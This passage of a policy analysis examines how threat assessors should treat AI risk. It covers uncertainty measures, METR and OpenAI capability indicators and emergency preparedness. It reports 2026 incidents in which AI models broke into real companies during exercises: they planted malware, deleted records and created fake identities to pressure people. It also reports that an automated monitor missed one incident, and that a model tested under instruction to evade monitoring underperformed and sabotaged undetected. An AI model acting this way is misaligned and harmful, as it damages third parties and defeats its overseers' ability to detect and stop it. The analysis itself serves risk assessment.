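- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one.
- **Probability**, judged from the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

The roll is random, but most of the difficulty comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. Lohn thinks ignorance of this kind also dominates the uncertainty about AI catastrophe, and that a single probability hides it. He would have experts divide their judgment into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The other measures follow:

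Belief = certainty that it will happen

Plausibility = certainty that it will happen + ignorance

Probability = certainty that it will happen ÷ (certainty that it will happen + certainty that it will not)

In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25 percent, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. The worried group's 25 percent could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, in which case Plausibility is also 0.25. It could equally mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, which gives a Plausibility of 0.997. A forecaster who means the first claims to understand the situation, while one who means the second has hardly any evidence either way. A minister should respond to them differently, perhaps by preparing for the danger in the first case and paying for research in the second.

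Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, say 0.0005. The skeptics would reach their 0.1 percent if they also had 0.4995 against, and the worried group would reach 25 percent if it had only 0.0015 against. They would then disagree about the case against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups. The worried experts were influenced by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Their Beliefs therefore probably did differ, although nobody had asked the question that would settle this.

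The distinction also matters when an analyst combines experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard method for combining evidence, gives a combined Belief of 32 percent if the rest of each judgment is ignorance, because neither expert has offered evidence against catastrophe, but only about 4 percent if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur. Experts who have merely read the same articles are not independent, and Lohn would use something closer to an average for them.

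He advises continuing to ask for the probability, but also asking separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. American and British intelligence analysts already separate likelihood from confidence, so this would be a fairly small change for them. Readers would learn more from separate assessments of the evidence on each side than from the phrase "low confidence".

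Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to put numbers on things they cannot know, that different rules for combining their answers can give strange results, and that people have had more practice with probabilities. Even an outlandish threat will have a high Plausibility if nobody has studied it, because nobody has gathered evidence against it. A high Plausibility is therefore a good reason to investigate a threat, though a poor one for ranking it above ransomware.

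### Indicators: is it getting closer?

Analysts who disagree about when superintelligence might arrive may still agree on which indicators to watch. METR and OpenAI both published useful measurements of such indicators in November 2026.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach a month of full-time human work around September 2027 and a year in the fall of 2028. These dates are simple extrapolations, and the pace could slow down or speed up.

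Part of the Ottawa workshop's second scenario was that by 2030, AI agents would complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days. Public models already do this about half the time on METR's tasks, four years early.

OpenAI measures how much of its own research AI can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that its agents, given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed 46 percent unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

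The best models METR tested succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less often on tasks of two to four hours. The most likely reason for the gap is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, whereas real research depends on unwritten knowledge and half-finished code. An analyst who relied on METR alone might think that AI could already replace a researcher for three days at a time. OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret because its staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate could stay level while the agents improve.

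Some readings on either scale would justify changing a threat assessment, though none would prove that superintelligence was near. The right-hand column below is an inference from the definition of superintelligence and the idea of an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research entirely on its own. It is not an official standard.

| Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Reading that would suggest superintelligence is approaching |
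|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months | Horizons of many months, including on work that is hard to score, with ever shorter doubling times |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks completed unaided | Nearly all tasks of every type, then whole projects that last for weeks |
| Human part in AI research | People hand tasks to agents | AI chooses the questions, runs the experiments and judges the results, and progress speeds up |
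| Breadth | Strong in software, uneven elsewhere | Better than the best specialists in nearly every field |

The third row probably matters most. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If agents did all the research and progress stayed at its old pace, the case for an intelligence explosion would look weaker. If progress sped up sharply as agents replaced human researchers, a government might have only months to respond.

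METR's scale also has an upper limit. It measures tasks by how long they take people, so it cannot measure an ability that no person has. It can show that a system is approaching human level in software, but not how far a system exceeds that level.

Analysts can learn little about loss of control from either measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* judged existing systems incapable of causing it. AI would first have to become much better at making and following long plans, concealing what it does, getting around its overseers, reaching systems in the real world and keeping people from turning it off. Several of these abilities match requirements on RAND's list, though RAND was studying extinction. Analysts would need to track each ability separately, because a less capable research agent might be harder to switch off than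 a brilliant one.

### What if the predictions fail?

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), an essay on military planning, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that the Pentagon needs long-range predictions but should expect many of them to fail, even if forecasting improves. He advised planners to shorten the time between deciding and building, delay decisions that can wait, buy adaptable equipment, build more for the short term, and keep competing approaches going.

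His advice implies that governments should not be confident in either early or late forecasts of superintelligence. A government that trusts the 2050 forecast should still train people who could inspect an AI laboratory next year, and one that expects superintelligence in 2027 should not spend its whole budget on that date. But adaptability helps only if governments get a chance to adapt. Navies can refit ships after a bad forecast, while a permanent loss of control might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. Governments therefore have to detect the danger early.

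In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. They wrote a plausible story about each threat, asked how officials would detect it and respond, and looked for gaps. In one story, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. The model can tell when it is being evaluated, and the safety team fears it may soon be able to escape the company's systems. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

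That gap would cost little to close. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies and regular government interviews with employees at the leading companies. They would also place resident inspectors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants, and create a unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers. Officials would agree in advance on what triggers each emergency plan, much as companies set capability thresholds, and practice the plans in drills. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 covers part of this, but it relies on companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. Inspectors and interviews could reveal problems that a company had missed or chosen not to report.

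Drills can also reveal disagreements among the people who would have to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND held with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI, a pandemic follows, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI fundamentally changed the threat from biological weapons or only made existing threats worse, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural disease.

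Plans for a rogue superintelligence are much harder to justify on other grounds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments prepare to isolate or destroy the data center where one emerges and, if it escapes, to shut down the internet and large parts of the world's computing. Participants in Ottawa warned that extreme measures, such as using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics, could cause mass starvation. Acting on a false alarm could therefore be catastrophic, so carrying out such a plan would require much stronger evidence than starting an inspection. Preparations that have other uses are safer. One participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages. Similarly, a hospital that can run for a week on paper records is also better prepared for ransomware.

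## Do today's AI systems already blur the line?

Today's AI systems blur the line more in ability than in control. The leading systems of late 2026 already outdo every human in a few fields, but they still do some office work worse than an ordinary employee. Some have also broken into real companies' computers without being asked to, while working on exercises that people had set. Anthropic published a detailed study of its own cases and found no sign that the systems had aims beyond the exercise.

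### Superhuman proofs, substandard office work

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof made with Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

At the end of that month, Anthropic published four papers on results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice codes are among the replacements for codes that a quantum computer could break. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack would need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that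 the attack does not break the new American standards but expects it to improve.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested leading models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees, and Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100 percent of the requirements. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

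In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. This failure would worry anyone who assesses threats, because an intelligence analyst would be making the same mistake by concluding that a border was quiet when the sensor was broken.

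The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. That probably explains much of the contrast with mathematics, because a computer can check a proof immediately, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a research plan is good.

Epoch's result has a built-in bias, though, because the test leaves out some of the work that AI can already do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. The tasks also come from a single organization, but a wider test gave similar results. The Decoder reported in July that AI agents could complete 16 percent of a set of freelance jobs to a professional standard, up from 2.5 percent eight months before. Both the low score and the rapid rise matter for a threat assessment.

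An AI system's ability can be uneven even within one field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes a test on solving problems in virology experiments. Astra scored 56 percent, while 36 virologists averaged 22 percent. On open-ended questions about correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41 percent, against 54 percent for a strong expert. An analyst who recorded that AI was "superhuman at biology" would be right only about the first test.

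### Can one superhuman skill be a strategic threat?

A system with a single skill can blur the line if that skill gives access to something a whole country depends on. In the Second World War, British codebreakers had machines that only tested possible settings of Germany's Enigma cipher, far faster than people could. The machines had no general intelligence, but the messages they helped to uncover were of great value to the Allies. The machines were useful only because thousands of people intercepted the signals, translated the messages and decided what to do.

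An AI system that excels in one field could play a similar role in an army or intelligence service, with people supplying the judgment it lacks. If a government had found a stronger version of the lattice attack and had a quantum computer to run it on, it would have had good reason to keep the attack secret and use it to read its rivals' messages.

Skill at finding software flaws is the more pressing example, because it needs no new hardware. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it did this with a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI does not compare Astra with the world's best human hackers, so these results show expert skill at machine speed but do not establish superhuman skill. The difference would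 matter little to a power company facing thousands of competent attempts at once.

Defenders can use the same skill. OpenAI is reporting flaws that Astra found to the people who maintain the software, and it gave a small group of testers first access to the model's most advanced security functions. These steps help most where owners can repair their systems quickly, which many hospitals and factories cannot do. James Fearon's objection to disarming strikes still applies, since a country can disconnect its most important weapons from networks.

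An AI system with one superhuman skill could probably give a state a serious advantage, at least for a while, but would be unlikely to bring lasting dominance. A government that watched only for superintelligence would get no warning of such a system.

### Models that broke into real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that another, unreleased model also played a key role. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

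Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents, which it announced on July 30. In August it found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported in September, in a fuller assessment, that it had found no other case as serious. Other companies' models were involved in similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers one that Meta confirmed, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers Google's.

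All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
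|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
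| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organizations | Decided that it was using a copy of the internet, then stopped when it recognized its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

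Anthropic concluded that its models showed biased reasoning, in that they tended to read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, in that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It had seen milder forms of both faults before.

In a recreated exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These rates suggest that the low number of incidents, four in 481 million transcripts, reflects how seldom the models faced such a situation more than how well they behaved when they did.

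OpenAI reports a sharper improvement. It built a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but models may behave better in tests than outside them, so it does not prove that Astra will always stay within its limits.

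### Accident, misuse or early loss of control?

Misuse is the easiest of the three to rule out, because the people who set the exercises wanted the models to attack a fictional target, and nobody meant to harm the real companies.

The incidents were partly accidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, describes the Hugging Face breach as more of a "containment story than an attacker story", in which long-established security basics still decided the outcome. Anthropic also thinks its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. But poor containment only explains how the AI systems could reach real targets, not why they broke into them.

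The accident explanation, that a faulty connection was to blame, does not fit a separate British case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. The Institute said these included creating fake identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a shared software project. Anthropic's September assessment does not cover this case, so its finding that the models never tried to hide what they had done does not apply here.

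The four incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control, because the models acted against their operators' wishes, but they do not clearly meet the other half, because nobody tried to stop the models. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours without human involvement, and Anthropic learned what had happened only when it searched its records. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, two months before the American agencies finished their annual assessment, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

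None of the four incidents would count as loss of control under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since an operator who was watching could presumably have regained control by ending the run. The case for including them is easier to make under the EU's broader definition. The models could fairly be described as acting recklessly while nobody was watching, which makes the incidents useful warnings about loss of control, though not full examples of it.

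Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A model can apparently get past its overseers without trying to, if they accept the same bad argument it did. METR is investigating all four incidents independently.

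### How developers grade danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases precautions on a model's capabilities in three areas where AI could contribute to severe harm, rather than on its general intelligence. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI explains in its summary of the framework that a High capability could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented ones.

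| Area | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without people | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical | Critical |
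| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research entirely by itself | Below High | High |

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A finding that it had reached that level followed on September 1, and OpenAI released the model two days later. General release came less than a month after the first public doubt, and a one-year threat assessment written that spring could not have taken any of this into account.

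Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back larger runs for longer. It then judged its new safeguards good enough for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was also preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organizations in testing Astra's abilities, but it still sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and judges its own safeguards. Analysts can treat a Critical rating as an indicator, but other developers might grade the same model differently.

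The wording of the two levels matters to the distinction between generative AI and superintelligence. By OpenAI's own rating, a publicly available generative model could already create new threats in cybersecurity, though many officials and commentators hold that present-day AI amplifies old threats and that only far more advanced systems could create new ones. OpenAI also says the same skill could cause severe harm if a malicious person used the model or if the model itself took unauthorized action. The rating shows how dangerous the skill is, but not whether a person or the model might act.

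Self-improvement is the closest of the three areas to superintelligence. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yet in the system card published the same day, the company judged that Astra was less beneficial than giving each researcher a good engineering assistant. The two statements are difficult to reconcile, and the rating is the better guide because it has a fixed definition. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the next version reached that level in November. The Critical level would require much more. One test for it is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

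The framework handles loss of control less well. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for dangers it can measure. It sets none for a model that acts independently for long periods, copies itself and resists shutdown, deliberately underperforms in tests, or undermines safeguards. It lists these behaviors as subjects for research, partly because some of them need better tests. The grades are therefore more informative about skills a human attacker could also use than about a system that might evade its operators.

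Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks differently, by where the harm comes from: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. Cyberattacks and biological weapons come under malicious use, while loss of control is a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability such as false answers and faulty code. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would therefore belong in the same group as an office agent that deletes the wrong files. This grouping suits the 2026 break-ins, which began as ordinary unreliability and had some features of loss of control.

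The two groups also rest on different evidence. Bengio and colleagues could draw on real attacks to assess malicious use, but relied mainly on laboratory tests and theoretical arguments for loss of control. They found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In February, they judged that existing systems could not cause it, though some of the relevant abilities were improving. The incidents that companies disclosed that summer do not overturn this judgment, but they provide some evidence from outside the laboratory.

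### A continuum or a difference in kind?

The case for a continuum in AI ability is strong, because no single release separates "generative AI" from what comes next. The self-improvement rating of OpenAI's flagship rose from below High to High in eleven weeks, and METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. If AI surpasses people one field at a time, as Michael Mazarr expects, an analyst who waits until it has surpassed them in every field may overlook the field that matters most.

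People who see a difference in kind can reply that general ability is more than a collection of skills. Besides breaking into a network, a hostile campaign requires someone to choose the target, guess how the victim will respond and notice when a result is wrong. Epoch's researchers found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Unlike a superintelligence, today's systems therefore still need people for the hardest parts of a campaign, and those people have governments, bank accounts and reputations that others can threaten.

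The other proposed difference is independent aims. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to coordinate with other AI agents. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task. A system with its own plans would be a different kind of adversary because it would keep looking for new openings after its operators closed the first one.

However, independent aims may matter less than they seem to. Rendall and colleagues argue that more resources would help an AI reach almost any goal, and the Mythos 5 incident is a small example. The model needed a phone number to open an account, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Money would have helped it complete an exercise that had nothing to do with money. A much more capable system could do great damage in this way while pursuing only the goal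 people gave it.

Confidence that present systems have no hidden aims depends on how well researchers can inspect them, and inspection may be getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra usually behaves better than the earlier model, with about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what its models said they believed. Its later finding of no hidden aims has better support, including experiments and direct study of the models' internal activity, but some of that support still comes from reading the models'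 explanations.

The continuum therefore describes ability better than it describes control. Ability can rise by a few points with each release. Control can also weaken gradually, as people watch less and give agents more access, but when an operator orders a system to stop, it either stops or carries on. In Anthropic's four cases, no operator gave that order during the attack.

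## Are the two risks confused, and does the confusion do harm?

Officials and commentators sometimes confuse present misuse of AI with the danger of superintelligence, though nobody appears to have measured how often. It is also uncertain how much harm this does. Critics have long argued that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present dangers. The best experiments found no consistent sign of this among the public, but they did not include officials.

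The confusion takes four main forms:

- using one word for both present-day AI and superintelligence
- offering a current system's test score as evidence that superintelligence is near
- dismissing future systems because present ones only amplify old threats
- prescribing one remedy for both risks without checking that it works against each

### One word for everything

The clearest example is the executive order of September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI. A week before Trump signed it, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the president was taking over an existing term of art. The order cites the abilities of frontier systems as the reason for the change. But according to Giella, it defines the new term by the old legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions"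 for goals that people set. The name therefore covers nearly all AI software, including spam filters, even though the stated reason for it applies to only a handful of models.

In a threat assessment, "criminals are using SI against hospitals" could mean a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails or the best hacking model in the world. An analyst who counted mentions of superintelligence in federal documents would probably find a sharp rise after September, even if the threats had not changed.

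The double meaning could also affect legislation. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would include spam filters. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by accident, because the order doesn't change statutes. Representative Ted Lieu also expects Congress to reserve the term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Readers who know about the order can allow for these differences in usage, but foreign analysts and future historians may not.

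### An IQ score as a forecast

Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution’s Outsized Impact on Deterrence* is an opinion essay by Rob Kittinger, a senior fellow at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. Kittinger writes that superintelligence is "just around the corner". He first cites a report that ChatGPT-5 Pro scored an IQ of 148 on a Mensa Norway test, which he says makes it "significantly smarter than most adult humans" in the United States. He adds that AI has started to write its own code and that Meta has offered researchers enormous salaries.

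Suppose the score is accurate. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 1,500 scores 148 or higher. That is roughly 180,000 American adults, and none of them comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The score may not even show that the model is as capable as those 180,000 people. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on the puzzles tend to do well at other mental work. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven, as Epoch AI's tests of office work showed. A model may also have seen similar puzzles during training. A single score also gives no rate of progress, so it cannot show that anything is imminent.

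Kittinger's point about code is better evidence, since AI that improves AI could lead to an intelligence recursion. His conclusion may also be right, but the measurements METR and OpenAI published in November 2026 support it much better than an IQ score does.

The weak inference matters because of what Kittinger builds on it. He imagines four conflicts between the United States and China:

1. China attacks American AI companies and assassinates their scientists until the United States threatens to use nuclear weapons. China then stops, but has already done enough damage to win the race.
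2. China is slightly behind, and launches a massive surprise attack that disables the United States.
3. One or both countries build superintelligence in secret and use it as a threat in diplomacy, without trusting it enough to use it.
4. Both build it in secret, and the two systems fight for control of every sector of society.

Kittinger does not predict that any of these will happen, but he insists that China "cannot be allowed to reach superintelligence first". A leader who acted on that advice because of a puzzle score could help cause the kind of crisis that Sarah Kreps fears. His practical recommendations are more modest. He wants the United States to physically isolate its command systems and learn to recognize when many small attacks are part of a larger one. Both measures make sense against hackers who use today's AI, so they do not depend on his forecast.

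### Judging future systems by present ones

The opposite mistake is to infer from the limits of current AI that future AI will not be much more dangerous. O'Shaughnessy (2023) came close to it in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He argued that AI's risks were often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". He noted that the systems of the time made up basic facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events. He also doubted that companies could sustain the rising cost of training, and thought that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI.

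These were reasonable observations in 2023, but some have held up poorly. Models still make things up, but companies kept paying for larger training runs, and AI agents now complete some research tasks unaided. O'Shaughnessy avoided the full error because he accepted that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would one day exist, and that evidence for it might emerge. Klippenstein comes closer to it when he treats the intelligence agencies' view of AI as a reason to dismiss fears of a machine uprising.

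A writer who argues that future AI will amplify old threats because present AI does needs a reason to think that future systems will differ only in degree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons, such as the ability of organizations to limit an AI system's power. They may be wrong, but they do not simply assume that future systems will differ only in degree.

A House of Lords committee also avoided confusing the two risks. It ranked immediate risks above catastrophic ones without treating the former as evidence against the latter. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. But it added that it could not rule out catastrophe, partly because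 there were no early-warning indicators.

### One threshold for every danger

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations. The order was aimed at models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It therefore used the amount of computation as a warning sign for both misuse and loss of control.

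Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that computing power is a poor guide to which AI systems people can use as weapons. Ukraine's armed forces use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and run them on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a leading AI chip. Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin, was made to train software that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule that covers only the largest models would miss systems like these.

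Gupta and Reddie write about weapons and do not assess loss of control. Computing power may be a better guide to loss of control than to weapons risk, because a system that could evade its operators in many situations would probably need the broad abilities that large training runs produce. The same threshold could then be useful against loss of control but miss an important kind of misuse. The 2023 order made one adjustment, setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU also uses a computing threshold, but its code of practice requires companies to assess loss of control separately from weapons and cyberattacks, which avoids much of the problem.

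### How common are these errors?

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) comes closest to measuring the confusion. It compared definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and found that writers mixed up several distinctions. For example, one guide defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. But the comparison covered only a handful of writings, mostly about research, and no threat assessments. To measure the four errors, researchers would need a representative sample of policy documents and at least two readers to classify them independently.

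Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from individual documents. The American intelligence agencies, the European Commission and MI5 mostly avoid the errors, though the American agencies do so partly by saying very little about future systems. Using one word for both is now official American practice, but agencies follow it unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that describes an agreement on the AI supply chain as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The other three errors are easy to illustrate, but a few examples cannot show whether they are common.

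### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

The complaint is at least ten years old. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". O'Shaughnessy later turned the complaint into three questions for policymakers:

- **Does it divert resources?** In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. They largely ignored the products companies were already selling. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress, he proposed licenses for future systems and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.
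- **Does it justify costly policies?** Belief in imminent superintelligence might lead the United States to restrict China's access to chips more severely and so raise the risk of conflict. Licenses for training advanced models would make it harder for small companies to compete.
- **Does it exclude people?** If superintelligence is a security emergency, officials will discuss it in places like the National Security Council and the G7. Civil rights groups and poorer countries have little voice there.

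AlgorithmWatch (2025), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously. But it similarly objects when superintelligence and AGI get "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

Gupta and Reddie make a related argument about security, although they don't discuss superintelligence directly. They use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Officials who believe this may feel safe because they control access to the most powerful chips, while an enemy builds targeting software with ordinary ones. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules.

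Gupta and Reddie think the mirage also makes policy unstable, because officials never specified which weapons their rules were supposed to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December the government approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. If officials had clearly defined the danger, they would at least have had to argue about whether these sales made it worse.

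As a remedy, Gupta and Reddie would define AI weaponization by intent and demonstrated ability, and have independent evaluators test for it. Evaluators would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule and a workable way to make it, not just describe a known nerve agent. The results would determine any limits on chips or software. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers might train their models to do well on such tests, and that whoever ran the tests would gain considerable power.

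Their evidence shows that a focus on the largest models can hide other dangers, but it doesn't show that fear of superintelligence caused this focus. They attribute it mostly to convenience. Officials can count chips and inspect shipments, and research had shown that larger training runs produced predictably better models, so even an official who thought superintelligence was impossible could have made the same mistake.

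O'Shaughnessy's examples have a similar gap. Altman may have avoided the copyright questions because he feared lawsuits, whatever he thought about superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions whether talk of existential risk causes the effects that critics attribute to it. One version of the argument blames such talk for hype and investment, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

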